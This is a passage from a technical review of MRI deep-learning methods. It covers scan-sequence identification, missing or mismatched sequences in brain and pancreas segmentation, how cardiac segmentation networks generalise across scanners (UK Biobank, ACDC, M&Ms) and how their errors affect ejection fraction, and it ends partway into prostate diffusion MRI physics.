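If errors occurred independently in each series, all four descriptions would be usable in 64% of examinations in the public collection. The true share may be higher, because errors probably cluster: one badly named protocol affects every patient scanned with it. Some descriptions, such as "axial", were vague rather than false, so they may leave an input empty instead of filling it with the wrong scan, as a false description would.

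Other research collections also have false or incomplete headers. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging Sequence Identification Using a Metadata Learning Approach* cites a report that over 15% of images had false headers, and found that nearly half the series from two study programmes had no Sequence Name.

Salome and colleagues also tested whether wrong labels affect a later analysis. They built two models to predict from contrast-enhanced scans how long patients would live without their tumour growing. For one model they chose the scans by description, which let in seven plain T1-weighted scans and three T2-weighted ones, and for the other they used an image classifier to choose them. The concordance index, the share of patient pairs that a model ranks in the right order, was 0.57 with the first method and 0.66 with the second. That is a large gain from replacing so few scans, but part of it may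 be chance because both models were tested by resampling the same patients.

### Programs that recognize the sequence

A program can identify a sequence without its name, either from numerical header fields such as TR, TE and TI or from the image. Kujawa and colleagues combined the two. They used 18,181 series from 703 children with neuroblastic tumours, scanned in several European countries on scanners from four manufacturers, and kept a fifth of them for testing. Using header fields alone, their program distinguished T1-weighted, T2-weighted and diffusion scans with an accuracy of 0.994. It detected contrast agent from the middle slice of the image, with a lower accuracy of 0.841.

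Even 0.841 is only modestly better than the 0.77 that a program would score by always answering "contrast", since about 77% of the T1-weighted test scans had contrast agent. The full pipeline labelled 149 of the 444 plain T1-weighted scans (a third) as contrast-enhanced, but only 9% of the enhanced ones as plain. The task may be hard because the scans covered many parts of the body, and a middle slice may contain no vessel or tumour that the agent would brighten. It seems easier in the brain, where the network that Salome and colleagues trained to separate plain from enhanced scans had an accuracy of 97.7% on the Heidelberg scans.

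The full program, MR-Class, uses six networks, five of which each recognize one type of scan. If no network's confidence reaches 95%, the program labels the series as unknown. After training on the 20,101 Heidelberg series, it was right for 96.7% of 11,333 series from other patients at the same hospital and 94.4% of the public ones. At 94.4% per series, and again assuming independent errors, MR-Class would get all four inputs right in 79% of examinations, compared with 64% for the descriptions.

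A change of manufacturer can reduce performance by more than that. Kujawa and colleagues cite a classifier for chest, abdominal and pelvic scans that had an overall accuracy of 0.994, but its F1 fell to 0.865 when it was tested across manufacturers. *Automated classification of body MRI sequences*, the study they cite, reports that training on scans from both manufacturers raised F1 to 0.988 on Philips scans and 0.993 on Siemens scans.

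In *Optimizing MRI sequence classification performance*, Mahmutoglu, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) used children's scans to test sequence classifiers trained on adults with glioblastoma. The adult collection was unusually varied, with 63,327 series from 249 hospitals. The test set had 2,383 series from children with brain and spinal tumours at 51 centres. ResNet-18, a standard network, identified 79.0% of the children's series correctly, compared with 72.8% for an older published classifier and 89.3% for MedViT, which combines convolutional and transformer layers.

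Besides anatomy, differences in field strength and series type may have contributed to the low scores on children's scans. The children's scans came from magnets as weak as 0.2T, while the adults' scanners started at 1T. The researchers grouped about 55% of the adult training series as "other", which includes diffusion scans, but only 9% of the children's series. A network trained on the adult mix may choose "other" too often. When the researchers stopped the networks from choosing the three series types that didn't occur in the children's data, ResNet-18's score rose to 80.9% and MedViT's to 90.5%. This correction is easy to apply, but it only works if someone already knows which series types to expect.

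### When a sequence is missing

Patients may be unable to have contrast agent, or may move and spoil a scan. Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2023), in *Brain tumour segmentation with incomplete imaging data*, cite a study that found motion artefacts in 7.5% of outpatient and 29.4% of inpatient examinations. They set out to measure what each sequence contributes to an outline. Four sequences can be combined in 2⁴ − 1 = 15 ways, leaving out the empty set. For each combination they trained one nnU-Net to outline the whole tumour and another to separate its parts, using the BraTS 2021 training cases. These are Dice scores for the whole tumour in cross-validation, with the scan times at their own hospital:

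| Sequences used | Dice | Scan time |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | 0.907 | 3.1 min |
| T1 with contrast | 0.908 | 3.1 min |
| FLAIR and T1 with contrast | 0.943 | 4.9 min |
| T1, T2 and FLAIR, no contrast | 0.942 | 6.4 min |
| All four | 0.945 | 9.5 min |

FLAIR and the contrast scan together almost matched the full set of sequences in about half the time. Using fewer sequences reduced segmentation accuracy more for the individual parts of the tumour than for the whole. With FLAIR alone, the network's Dice score for the dead and non-enhancing part was only 0.701.

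For enhancing tumour, networks without the contrast scan scored between 0.756 (T1 alone) and 0.790 (T1, T2 and FLAIR). The highest score for any part of the tumour, with any set of sequences, was 0.891, so leaving out contrast lowered the best score for enhancing tumour by at most 0.10. Volumes agreed much better than outlines, and the estimates made without contrast explained 95 to 98% of the variation in enhancing volume between patients. But large tumours tend to have large enhancing parts, so a network can estimate the volume well from tumour size and still draw the edge in the wrong place.

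Ruffle and colleagues suggest that these results call for a new understanding of enhancement, since a network can find it without contrast. A simpler explanation is that glioblastomas often have a rim of enhancing tissue around a centre of dead tissue. The dead tissue is visible on scans without contrast, so a network could learn to draw the usual rim around it. A tumour that looks typical on those scans but doesn't enhance would be a harder test, and Ruffle and colleagues call for research on whether a network can detect the presence of any enhancement.

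They also tested the networks on 50 patients from their own hospital, ten of them scanned after surgery. The 15 sequence combinations ranked similarly to how they had in the BraTS data. However, the reference outlines for the parts of the tumour were corrected predictions from their own four-sequence network, which makes it easier for the networks to agree with them.

### Blanking, dropout and invented images

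Each network in that study trained on exactly the sequences it later received. A hospital usually has one network that needs all four, and the easiest way to run it without FLAIR is to fill the FLAIR input with zeros. *A single model for glioblastoma segmentation with and without T2-FLAIR* (2026) tested this on 403 patients from the University of Pennsylvania, using networks trained on patients from elsewhere. The median whole-tumour Dice scores were:

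| Network | FLAIR present | FLAIR missing |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on all four sequences | 0.955 | 0.604 |
| Trained with FLAIR dropout | 0.956 | 0.926 |
| Trained on the other three only | cannot use FLAIR | 0.935 |
| TumorSynth, built for any contrast | 0.902 | 0.884 |

The standard network underestimated tumour volume by an average of 45.6 ml. Its scores for the tumour core and the enhancing tumour barely changed, so most of what it missed was swelling. nnU-Net's z-scoring of its input probably contributes. It sets average brightness to zero, so a FLAIR input full of zeros is equivalent to a scan with no bright spots.

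FLAIR dropout trains a network to handle examinations with no FLAIR scan. During training, the researchers replaced the FLAIR scan with zeros in a random 35% of samples, so the network learned to find swelling on the T2-weighted scan when FLAIR was blank. This network could handle patients with or without FLAIR. When FLAIR was missing, it did slightly worse than a network trained only on the other three sequences, but when FLAIR was present, it scored 1.7 points higher on whole-tumour Dice because the three-sequence network couldn't use that scan.

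Both of these cases are artificial, because every patient had a FLAIR scan. *Multi-class glioma segmentation on real-world data with missing MRI sequences* included 99 external patients whose hospitals had actually skipped a sequence, and found no significant difference in accuracy between them and 128 patients with complete examinations. For glioblastoma, nnU-Net's median whole-tumour Dice was 0.96 for incomplete and 0.94 for complete examinations. The two groups were different patients, so the comparison can't show what each incomplete examination would have scored with all four sequences.

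More general designs accept any subset of sequences. *Bridging Annotation Gaps* (2026) traces them back to HeMIS, a network that processes each sequence separately and combines the results by taking their average and variance, which it can compute for any number of sequences. *Uncertainty-aware feature mapping and adaptive inference for brain tumor segmentation* (2026) describes a network that handles a missing contrast scan by estimating the internal signals the scan would have produced and giving uncertain estimates less weight. On BraTS 2021, the network was more accurate than the earlier methods in the comparison, with the largest gain for enhancing tumour.

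Another option is to synthesize the missing scan with a generative network and pass it to the four-input network. A synthetic FLAIR made from the other three scans adds no information about the patient to those three. A network trained directly on the three scans can use the same information, and it scores 0.935 without FLAIR. Synthesis mainly helps a hospital that can't retrain its tumour network.

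Synthetic contrast is riskier because a plain scan can't show whether blood vessels are leaking, only tissue changes that often go with leaks. Some glioblastoma drugs make the vessels leak less, so a generator trained on untreated tumours could add a bright rim in a patient whose rim no longer enhances. It could also leave out a small new spot that does enhance.

Dropout networks and networks that estimate internal signals can make the same mistake in the outline itself. But a synthetic image can also mislead a radiologist who takes it for a real scan, so it should be visibly labelled as synthetic.

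### The wrong sequence in the right place

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested a pancreas segmentation network on a sequence it had not been trained on. Their paper, *Rethink Domain Generalization in Heterogeneous Sequence MRI Segmentation*, introduced PancreasDG, a collection of 563 T1-weighted scans from six institutions. They trained nnU-Net on scans from two hospitals, all in the venous phase, when the injected contrast agent has reached the veins. They tested it on venous-phase scans from three other hospitals and out-of-phase scans from two sources. In an out-of-phase scan, the echo time makes the signals of water and fat cancel in voxels that contain both.

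On the out-of-phase scans, nnU-Net had Dice scores of 0.436 and 0.356. On venous-phase scans, the gaps between hospitals shrank as the researchers added training data, and the scores fluctuated less with larger test sets. Some of the hospital effects in earlier, smaller studies may therefore be chance differences between patients. Increasing training from 100 to 1,000 passes improved the results on venous-phase scans at every hospital but worsened them on out-of-phase scans. A developer who tested only on venous-phase scans would therefore choose the version that does worse on out-of-phase scans.

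Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CrossPan*, used a larger collection of 1,386 scans from eight centres, which also includes T2-weighted scans. They also tested their networks on 60 scans from AMOS, a public collection that seems to consist mostly of T1-weighted images. These are nnU-Net's Dice scores:

| Trained on | Tested on | Dice |
|---|---|---|
| T1-weighted | T1-weighted, same collection | 0.835 |
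| T1-weighted | AMOS | 0.816 |
| T1-weighted | T2-weighted, same collection | 0.0003 |
| T1-weighted and out-of-phase | T2-weighted, same collection | 0.161 |
| All three sequences | All three, same collection | 0.818 |

The model's score fell by only 0.02 on the outside collection, but it failed when given T2-weighted scans instead of T1-weighted ones. Peng and colleagues explain that the pancreas is dark against bright fat in their T1-weighted scans, and that the reverse is true in T2-weighted ones. Histogram matching barely helped, because rescaling can't change which tissue is brighter.

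Switching from T1 to T2 is about the largest sequence change a hospital could make, whereas moving between hospitals that run the same type of scan is a mild change. The comparison doesn't cover smaller differences in TE or TI, which are among the ways hospitals differ in practice.

Methods designed to help networks generalize did little when the training data had only one sequence, but worked better when it had two. After training on T2-weighted and out-of-phase scans, nnU-Net scored 0.326 on T1-weighted scans. Adding RandConv, which passes the training images through random filters, raised the score to 0.554.

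Large-scale pretraining helped more. Zhang and colleagues pretrained a network on many CT and MRI collections, including 6,500 unlabelled MRI scans of various sequences, then fine-tuned it on venous-phase scans. They report Dice scores on the out-of-phase scans of 0.704 and 0.666 when the network was given a box marking the pancreas, and 0.657 and 0.610 without it. The scores without the box are fairer to compare with nnU-Net's 0.436 and 0.356, and the gain is still large.

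MedSAM2, a general outlining network with no training on these pancreas scans, scored 0.573 on T2-weighted scans. Peng and colleagues attribute this to its knowledge of shapes. But like SAM 2.1 in the test on Nigerian tumour scans, it is designed to start from a prompt such as a box, which shows it where to look, and finding a small organ is a large part of the task.

### Refusing the wrong input

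The segmentation networks in these studies could not reject an unsuitable scan, because they assign every voxel to one of the tissue classes they were trained on and have no output for "wrong type of scan". The result a user sees therefore depends on how the network fails.

On T2-weighted scans, the nnU-Net trained to outline the pancreas on T1 often returned an empty outline. This is an obvious error for the pancreas, which nearly everyone has, but an empty outline for a tumour or lesion can be mistaken for a normal result. SegResNet, another network in the same test, did return an outline, but its Dice score was 0.013 and its boundary error about 81 mm, so it was marking some other part of the abdomen. The error made by the tumour network without FLAIR is harder to notice than either of these, because it outlined the core correctly and only included too little of the surrounding swelling.

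MR-Class can decline to label a scan, with mixed results. On the public collection it marked 8.7% of the T2-weighted scans as unknown, which a person would then have to check. Across both test collections it also accepted 76 diffusion images as T2-weighted, even though it required 95% confidence. Diffusion images also have T2 weighting, so the mistake is understandable, but a higher threshold might not prevent it. About a fifth of its 620 errors involved large tumours that had pushed the ventricles out of place, in patients for whom a tumour program matters most.

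Salome and colleagues suggest comparing the description with the image classifier's output and sending disagreements to a person. A system could also check the numerical settings, since a series labelled FLAIR with a TI of zero is suspect. To check for contrast, it could compare the two T1-weighted scans, because large veins should be brighter after the injection. If a required scan is missing, the system should use a network trained for that case or stop, and in either case list the series it used next to the result.

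A program that chooses a network according to which scans are present can be misled by a FLAIR scan ruined by the patient's movement. The scan still counts as present, so the program would send it to the four-input network. The FLAIR dropout study proposes using a single network to avoid this problem. But its researchers tested only blank FLAIR inputs, and they acknowledge that a damaged scan could still affect the outline unless a quality check removes it first.

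Peng and colleagues advise against using a network trained on one sequence in hospitals with mixed protocols unless someone has tested it on several sequences. For a network that only works on T1-weighted scans, blocking other scans may be simpler than retraining. Scans have to be blocked before any file conversion that strips the header, as happened to the scans in CrossPan. After that, only the image is left to check, and some errors, such as an ADC map stored in the wrong units, may not be visible in it.

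## Heart segmentation models trained on UK Biobank

UK Biobank scans every participant's heart with the same protocol, whereas hospital archives mix different sequences. *Cardiac aging synthesis from cross-sectional data with conditional generative adversarial networks* (Campello, Xia et al., 2022) describes scans of 43,352 participants aged 45 to 82, all from one scanner model, the 1.5T Siemens Aera. The participants volunteered for a study of the general population, so most have healthy hearts. The dataset covers many people but only one way of scanning them, so a network trained on it is a good test of how well training on a large, uniform dataset carries over to other hospitals' scans.

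### What cine MRI measures

A cine scan is a short film of the beating heart. The scanner collects data over several heartbeats while the patient holds their breath, then sorts the data by the phase of the heartbeat. UK Biobank cine scans have 50 frames and about ten slices across the heart. The slices are 8 mm thick with 2 mm gaps between them, and the pixels are 1.8 mm wide.

On each slice, a person or program outlines the cavity of the left ventricle, which pumps blood around the body, the muscle wall around it (the myocardium) and the cavity of the right ventricle. Adding up the outlined areas across the slices gives the volumes. The most important number is the ejection fraction, the share of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out in one beat:

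EF = (EDV − ESV) / EDV

End-diastolic volume (EDV) is the ventricle's volume when it is fullest, and end-systolic volume (ESV) is its volume when it has contracted. In *Precision measurement of cardiac structure and function in cardiovascular magnetic resonance*, Davies, Augusto and colleagues (2022) measured an average EDV of 145 ml and an average ESV of 51 ml in 98 healthy people, which gives an ejection fraction of 65%.

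The usual cine sequence is balanced steady-state free precession (bSSFP). It sends a pulse about every 3 ms and reuses the magnetization left over from the last, which makes blood bright and muscle dark. An uneven magnetic field can cause dark bands, because the signal vanishes where the field is off by enough to turn the magnetization an extra half-turn between pulses. With 3 ms between pulses, that happens at an offset of 167 Hz. The lungs distort the field near the heart, and the distortion grows with field strength, so a spot that is off by 100 Hz at 1.5T is off by 200 Hz at 3T. A dark band can therefore cross the heart at 3T when none did at 1.5T. The pulses also heat the body about four times as much at 3T, so operators often use smaller flip angles, which reduces the contrast between blood and muscle. Scans at 1.5T have fewer of these problems but more noise.

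### A network trained on one scanner

Bai, Sinclair and colleagues (2017), in *Automated cardiovascular magnetic resonance image analysis with fully convolutional networks*, trained a network on heart scans from 3,975 UK Biobank participants, which eight people had outlined by hand. On scans from 600 other participants, the network's outlines matched the hand-drawn ones about as closely as three experts' outlines matched one another. Its ejection fractions differed from the manual ones by 3.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.0 to 3.8 points between experts.

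They then ran the network on two collections of mostly sick patients. LVSC 2009 comes from a challenge in outlining the left ventricle, and ACDC 2017 from one on diagnosing heart disease, with scans from a single French hospital. They also fine-tuned the network on 15 LVSC patients and 80 ACDC patients, which took about two hours, and tested it on others. These are the Dice scores:

| Structure | UK Biobank (600 people) | LVSC (15), as trained | LVSC, fine-tuned | ACDC (20), as trained | ACDC, fine-tuned |
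|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left cavity | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Myocardium | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| Right cavity | 0.90 | no outlines | no outlines | 0.60 | 0.88 |

Before fine-tuning, the scores varied widely between patients, with standard deviations of 0.18 to 0.35. The network evidently segmented some hearts well and failed almost completely on others.

The scanners may not be the main cause of the poorer results on ACDC, because two-thirds of its patients were scanned on a 1.5T Siemens Aera, the same scanner model that UK Biobank uses. ACDC also differed from UK Biobank in its pixel size, its patients and the people who drew the outlines.

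### Preparing a network for other hospitals

A later network trained on the same 3,975 people did much better on images from elsewhere without any fine-tuning. Chen, Bai and colleagues describe it in *Improving the generalizability of convolutional neural network-based segmentation on CMR images*. In both training and use, the software resamples each image to 1.25 mm pixels, crops it and converts the brightness of each slice to z-scores. During training, it also randomly flips each image, rotates it by up to 30 degrees and rescales it by a factor between 0.7 and 1.4. Random contrast changes helped only slightly, so the team left them out.

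To see which steps mattered, they trained further networks, each with one step missing, for a fifth of the usual time:

| Step left out | UK Biobank, myocardium | ACDC, left cavity | ACDC, myocardium | ACDC, right cavity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.847 | 0.873 | 0.744 | 0.750 |
| Resampling | 0.836 | 0.811 | 0.614 | 0.575 |
| Random rescaling | 0.845 | 0.785 | 0.640 | 0.596 |
| Random flips | 0.849 | 0.858 | 0.705 | 0.681 |
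| Random rotation | 0.848 | 0.869 | 0.733 | 0.722 |

The values in the UK Biobank column barely change, so a developer who tested only on UK Biobank would have seen no reason to include any of these steps. The two most important steps concern the size of the heart in pixels. A ventricle 50 mm wide spans 28 pixels in a UK Biobank scan, but between 22 and 64 in the hospital scans that Chen and colleagues used for testing. Much of the apparent scanner effect was therefore a mismatch in pixel size, which any program can correct using the file header.

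Using a network with about a sixteenth of the weights also lowered the myocardium score, from 0.88 to 0.83 in UK Biobank and more sharply, from 0.81 to 0.66, in ACDC.

With the full recipe, the new network had Dice scores of 0.90 for the left cavity, 0.81 for the myocardium and 0.82 for the right cavity on 100 ACDC patients. The network of Bai and colleagues scored 0.81, 0.70 and 0.68 on the same patients. The other test used 599 people with severe aortic stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), scanned at six British hospitals on nine scanner models. The new network scored 0.89 for the left cavity and 0.83 for the myocardium, and Bai's network scored 0.82 and 0.74.

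Scanner manufacturer made almost no difference in the stenosis patients. The network was trained only on Siemens scans, but its myocardium score was 0.85 on Philips scans and 0.83 on Siemens scans. Neither test included GE scans.

### Where the network still failed

The network scored similarly on the left cavity in ACDC at 1.5T (0.89) and 3T (0.91). These scores leave out six patients with Dice below 0.5, whom Chen and colleagues removed so that a few very low scores would not dominate the small 3T group. The patient counts show that two of the 67 patients at 1.5T and four of the 33 at 3T were removed, which gives failure rates of 3% and 12%. With only six failures, a gap at least this large in favour of 1.5T would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

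Poor image quality caused some of the failures. In one 1.5T scan, a bright stripe of noise around the heart kept the network from finding the left ventricle, and in one 3T scan dark artefacts broke up the ventricle's shape.

Unusual hearts caused other errors. The network drew the myocardium too thin in people with hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a disease that thickens the heart wall, and performed poorly where an old heart attack had left the wall very thin. In patients with an abnormal right ventricle, the myocardium score was only 0.74. Across ACDC, the network underestimated left ventricular mass by 17 g on average.

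The top and bottom slices of the heart are hard for both people and networks to segment. At the base, the ventricle meets the atrium and the outflow tract, and the annotator must decide whether a slice still belongs to the ventricle. A cavity 50 mm wide has an area of about 20 cm², so including or leaving out one slice, with its gap, changes the volume by about 20 ml. Bai and colleagues asked two analysts to compare the first network's outlines with manual ones. The analysts saw good agreement on 40% and 33% of basal slices, compared with 85% and 92% of slices in the middle of the heart. Where the outlines differed at the base, though, both analysts preferred the network's slightly more often than the manual one.

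### Unseen manufacturers in the M&Ms challenge

GE and Canon scanners appear in a collection made for this purpose. Campello, Gkontra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Centre, Multi-Vendor and Multi-Disease Cardiac Segmentation*, report on the M&Ms challenge, which has 375 scans from six hospitals in Spain, Canada and Germany. Teams received 150 outlined scans, half from Siemens scanners (vendor A) and half from Philips (vendor B). They also got 25 GE scans (vendor C) without outlines and no Canon scans (vendor D) at all. They could not use outside data, so none of these networks had trained on UK Biobank. The test set had 40 patients per manufacturer. These are Dice scores averaged over the three structures:

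| Network | Siemens | Philips | GE | Canon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winning team | 0.889 | 0.893 | 0.876 | 0.876 |
| Standard 2D nnU-Net | 0.866 | 0.868 | 0.844 | 0.856 |
| Plain U-Net, no augmentation | 0.868 | 0.872 | 0.818 | 0.859 |
| Last-placed team | 0.655 | 0.828 | 0.755 | 0.377 |

A plain U-Net's score fell by about 0.05 on GE scans and 0.01 on Canon scans. The winners' score fell by less than 0.02 on either. They used nnU-Net with extra random changes to brightness, contrast, noise and the histogram, and the next two teams did much the same. The last-placed team used a generative network to create extra training images. That method cannot imitate a manufacturer's scans without examples of them, but another team that used it came fifth, so the method can't fully explain the last-placed team's collapse on Canon scans.

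Intensity augmentation seemed to help in the challenge, whereas random contrast added little to the UK Biobank network. This may be because the challenge networks trained on 150 people instead of 3,975, and their test included scanners from two new manufacturers. The teams' methods also differed in many other ways, so the ranking is only weak evidence for the value of any single technique.

Six years later, the gains on this split are small. *Robust Cardiac MRI Segmentation under Unseen Vendor Shift* (Lee, 2026), a master's thesis at Duke University, trained only on Siemens and Philips scans and used a diffusion model to restyle them. Restyling the scans in advance improved results on the two training manufacturers but not consistently on the others. Generating a few versions of each image during training and choosing one based on the network's current error on it worked better. The selection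 rule increasingly chose the unaltered image, so Lee had to force a random choice some of the time. Mean Dice rose from 0.7261 to 0.7339 on GE and from 0.7801 to 0.7822 on Canon.

Both final scores are below those of the plain U-Net from 2020, although differences in scoring, such as how empty slices are treated, may partly explain this. The gain on GE is much smaller than the 0.058 difference between the plain U-Net and the winning entry, which used no generated images.

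Other recent papers use the M&Ms scans but test differently, so their scores are not in the table. *BCMDA* (2026) reports a Dice score of 0.823 after training with only five outlined scans plus unlabelled ones, and finds Canon scans difficult because of their low contrast. *FGCARL* (2026) presents a method for continually adapting a network to new data, and reports particularly large gains over other methods on GE scans. In *PULSE* (2025), Ghouse, Alsharqi and colleagues trained a network on ACDC alone. On 20 M&Ms patients it scored 0.876 for the left cavity, slightly above its ACDC result, but only 0.688 for the myocardium.

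### Training on thirteen institutions

Davies and colleagues took the opposite approach to UK Biobank, training on fewer people (1,923) but choosing them for variety. The scans came from 13 institutions in three countries and ten scanner models from Siemens, Philips and GE, and covered both field strengths and nine conditions, from athletes' hearts to amyloidosis. When a network drew an impossible shape, they traced the error back to the training outlines and corrected those. They dealt with the problem of the basal slice by using the long-axis views, which run along the heart, to locate the valve at the base and cut off any volume beyond it.

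Two experts then looked for outlines with an obvious error that affected at least 5% of the heart's volume. They found 72 in 34,486 images, or one in 479. Most came from features missing from the training data, such as a clot along the wall or fluid around the heart. The rate could be higher per patient, at up to 5% in the largest test set, where 63 images from 1,277 patients had errors.

To measure precision, the team used 109 people who had each been scanned twice, leaving the scanner after the first scan. Between the two scans, ejection fraction varied by 4.2% of the measured value for the network, 6.0% for the clinicians and 10.4% for a commercial program. Both scans of a person were made under nearly identical conditions, so the test can't show whether the network would give that person the same ejection fraction on another manufacturer's scanner. A precise network can still measure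 consistently too high or too low. This one measured ejection fraction about 2 percentage points lower than the clinicians, so Davies and colleagues calculated a separate normal range for it.

The published results for this network include no Dice scores, so they can't be used to rank it against the network trained on UK Biobank. The evidence for training on varied data is that errors were rare when the network was tested on routine patients at a new American hospital. The UK Biobank network has had no comparable test on consecutive patients.

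### From Dice to ejection fraction

Doctors base decisions on the ejection fraction, not on the Dice score. Guidelines commonly recommend considering an implanted defibrillator at an ejection fraction of 35% or below and certain heart-failure drugs at 40% or below. During some cancer treatments, a fall of more than 10 percentage points to below 50% is a warning sign of heart damage.

The same Dice score can go with very different ejection fractions. Take a patient with an EDV of 200 ml and an ESV of 130 ml, so an ejection fraction of exactly 35%. If a network's outline lies entirely inside the true one, a Dice score of D means that it captures D / (2 − D) of the volume. At 0.94 that is 89%, and at 0.90 it is 82%. Suppose the network scores 0.94 at end-diastole and 0.90 at end-systole:

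| Error in the outlines | EDV | ESV | Ejection fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 ml | 130 ml | 35% |
| Right size, wrong position | 200 ml | 130 ml | 35% |
| Both too small | 177 ml | 106 ml | 40% |
| Both too large | 226 ml | 159 ml | 30% |

The errors would cancel fully only if both volumes were wrong by the same proportion. Here they cancel only partly, because the contracted cavity is smaller and the same error at its edge removes a larger share of its volume. If only the end-systolic outline were too small, the measured ejection fraction would be 47%, and the patient could miss both the defibrillator and the drugs.

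The same calculation works for the manufacturer effect in the M&Ms challenge. The plain U-Net's left-cavity Dice was 0.908 on Siemens scans and 0.863 on GE scans. If all the extra error made the end-systolic outline smaller, this patient's ejection fraction would rise by 4.7 points. For the winning team, whose score fell from 0.923 to 0.903, the rise would be 2.2 points. Real errors go in both directions and partly cancel, so the typical effect should be smaller.

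Measured errors confirm that Dice is a poor guide to accuracy in ejection fraction. Ghouse and colleagues' network had a left-cavity Dice of only 0.873 in ACDC, but its average ejection-fraction error was 2.9 points, slightly less than the 3.2 points of the UK Biobank network that scored 0.94. Enlarged hearts in ACDC may help explain this, because the same volume error changes the ejection fraction less in a larger ventricle. A 5 ml error in ESV shifts it by 1.8 points in ACDC's patients with dilated cardiomyopathy, whose left ventricles hold 285 ml on average, and by 3.8 points in the healthy group, whose left ventricles hold 130 ml. Poor outlines have a clearer effect on measurements of the myocardium. Ghouse and colleagues' network had an error in muscle mass of 47 g, more than a third of the average mass in ACDC.

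*A versatile foundation model for cine cardiac magnetic resonance image analysis tasks* (2025) reports that a U-Net trained from scratch on M&Ms had errors of 4.9 points for the left ventricle and 6.4 for the right.

Whether an error of 3 points in ejection fraction matters depends on the patient. A healthy volunteer whose reading is 62% instead of 65% gets the same advice. In ACDC, patients with a previous heart attack have an average ejection fraction of 31% with a standard deviation of 8 points, so if the values follow a normal distribution, about a quarter of them lie within 3 points of the 35% cut-off for a defibrillator. One of the two top-ranked entries on ACDC's *Leaderboard* (2022) has an average error of −0.4 points with a standard deviation of 2.7. Even with that network, about one in six patients with a true value of 38% would get a reading below 35%. Human readers make errors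 of similar size, and a cardiologist would rarely decide on a borderline number alone.

For follow-up, Davies and colleagues calculate that a change between two scans must exceed 7.0 points with their network, or 8.7 with clinicians, before it is likely to be real. A constant offset between two scanners would add to that.

### Scanner or disease

UK Biobank includes few people with heart disease, so a hospital's scans usually differ from the training data in both the patients and the scanner. Several of the tests above hold one of these two factors fixed.

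Of the 600 UK Biobank test participants, 39 had heart disease and were scanned with the same scanner and protocol as the rest. Bai and colleagues found the same Dice scores in these 39 as in the full test set, except in the myocardium, where they were 0.01 lower. Heart disease mild enough for a person to volunteer for a research scan therefore has almost no effect on segmentation accuracy, but people with severe disease rarely volunteer.

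On the 20 people in ACDC without heart disease, the network of Chen and colleagues scored 0.91, 0.83 and 0.85 for the three structures, compared with 0.94, 0.88 and 0.90 in UK Biobank. More than half of the total drop on ACDC is therefore present in healthy hearts. The cause could be the scanner, the protocol or the annotation, because the two datasets had different rules for outlining the right ventricle near the base. The effect of disease varied by condition. The left-cavity score was 0.94 in dilated hearts, as high as in UK Biobank, but 0.84 in thickened ones.

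The British patients with aortic stenosis all had the same main diagnosis, and switching from Siemens to Philips made a difference of at most 0.02. Together these results suggest that a network with enough training data and corrected pixel sizes loses little when switched between these two manufacturers.

The M&Ms challenge is less suited to the question. GE and Canon scans each come from one hospital, and 19 of the 75 GE patients had heart disease from high blood pressure, compared with four of the 221 people from the three hospitals that supplied outlined training scans. *Studying Robustness of Semantic Segmentation under Domain Shift in cardiac MRI* (2020) names both the manufacturers and the uneven mix of diseases as likely causes of differences between its M&Ms groups. The result for a single manufacturer is also ambiguous. The Canadian hospital and the Spanish one both used Siemens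 scanners, and accuracy was lower at the Canadian one, but its scanner was a 3T model and over half of its patients had conditions outside the main disease groups. Every hospital scanned some healthy volunteers, so Campello and colleagues' data would allow a comparison of volunteers alone, although the Canadian hospital supplied only three.

*The Impact of Domain Shift on Left and Right Ventricle Segmentation* (2021) has the most direct design, using 1,373 routine scans from one London hospital trust. A cardiologist outlined both ventricles, and the researchers grouped the scans by three scanners and three disease groups so they could change one factor while keeping the other the same. Changing the scanner lowered accuracy more than changing the disease group did, and accuracy fell more for the right ventricle than the left. One scanner was the Siemens Aera, the model used by UK Biobank,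 and the other two were Philips machines at 1.5T and 3T. The scanner effect was stronger than for the UK Biobank network, which lost little accuracy on another manufacturer's scanners, possibly because that network was trained on more people (3,975).

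## Diffusion maps of the prostate from different scanners

Heart segmentation networks use weighted images, whose brightness has no physical unit. Prostate cancer detection software usually also receives a map of the apparent diffusion coefficient (ADC), an estimate of how freely water moves in each voxel. ADC has a physical unit, so the same tissue should get the same value on every scanner. In practice, the value depends on settings that each hospital chooses, and a cancer detector can fail completely on scans made with settings absent from its training data.

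Radiologists use the diffusion images to grade a prostate scan on PI-RADS (the Prostate Imaging Reporting and Data System), a scale from 1 to 5 for how likely the man is to have clinically significant cancer, the kind that may need treatment. According to *Diffusion MRI preprocessing affects ADC estimation and automatic PI-RADS v2.1 classification* (Kanakis, Perslev and colleagues, 2026), a man with a score of 1 or 2 has a low risk and may avoid a biopsy, a 3 is indeterminate, and a 4 or 5 calls for further investigation. In the peripheral zone, the outer part of the gland where most prostate cancers grow, the score depends mainly on the diffusion images.

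### How a scanner measures diffusion

A diffusion scan adds two strong gradient pulses to a spin echo, one on each side of the second radio pulse. The first gradient pulse shifts the phase of each hydrogen nucleus by an amount that depends on its position, and the second undoes the shift. For water that has stayed in place, the two cancel. Water that has moved in the meantime keeps part of the shift, and because the molecules in a voxel move by different amounts, their signals partly cancel and the voxel darkens. The b-value, in s/mm², sets how strong this darkening is:

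b = γ²G²δ²(Δ − δ/3)

Here γ is a constant for hydrogen, G is the strength of the gradient, δ is how long each gradient pulse lasts and Δ is the time between their starts. If the signal falls exponentially as b rises, so that S(b) = S₀ · e^(−b·ADC), two images are enough to calculate

ADC = ln(S₁/S₂) / (b₂ − b₁)

where S₁ and S₂ are the brightness of the same voxel at the b-values b₁ and b₂. Both images have the same TR and TE, so coil sensitivity, proton density, T1 and T2 affect them equally and divide out. ADC in tissue is around 0.001 mm²/s. Researchers therefore usually give it in units of 10⁻³ mm²/s, in which an ADC of 1.3 means 0.0013 mm²/s.

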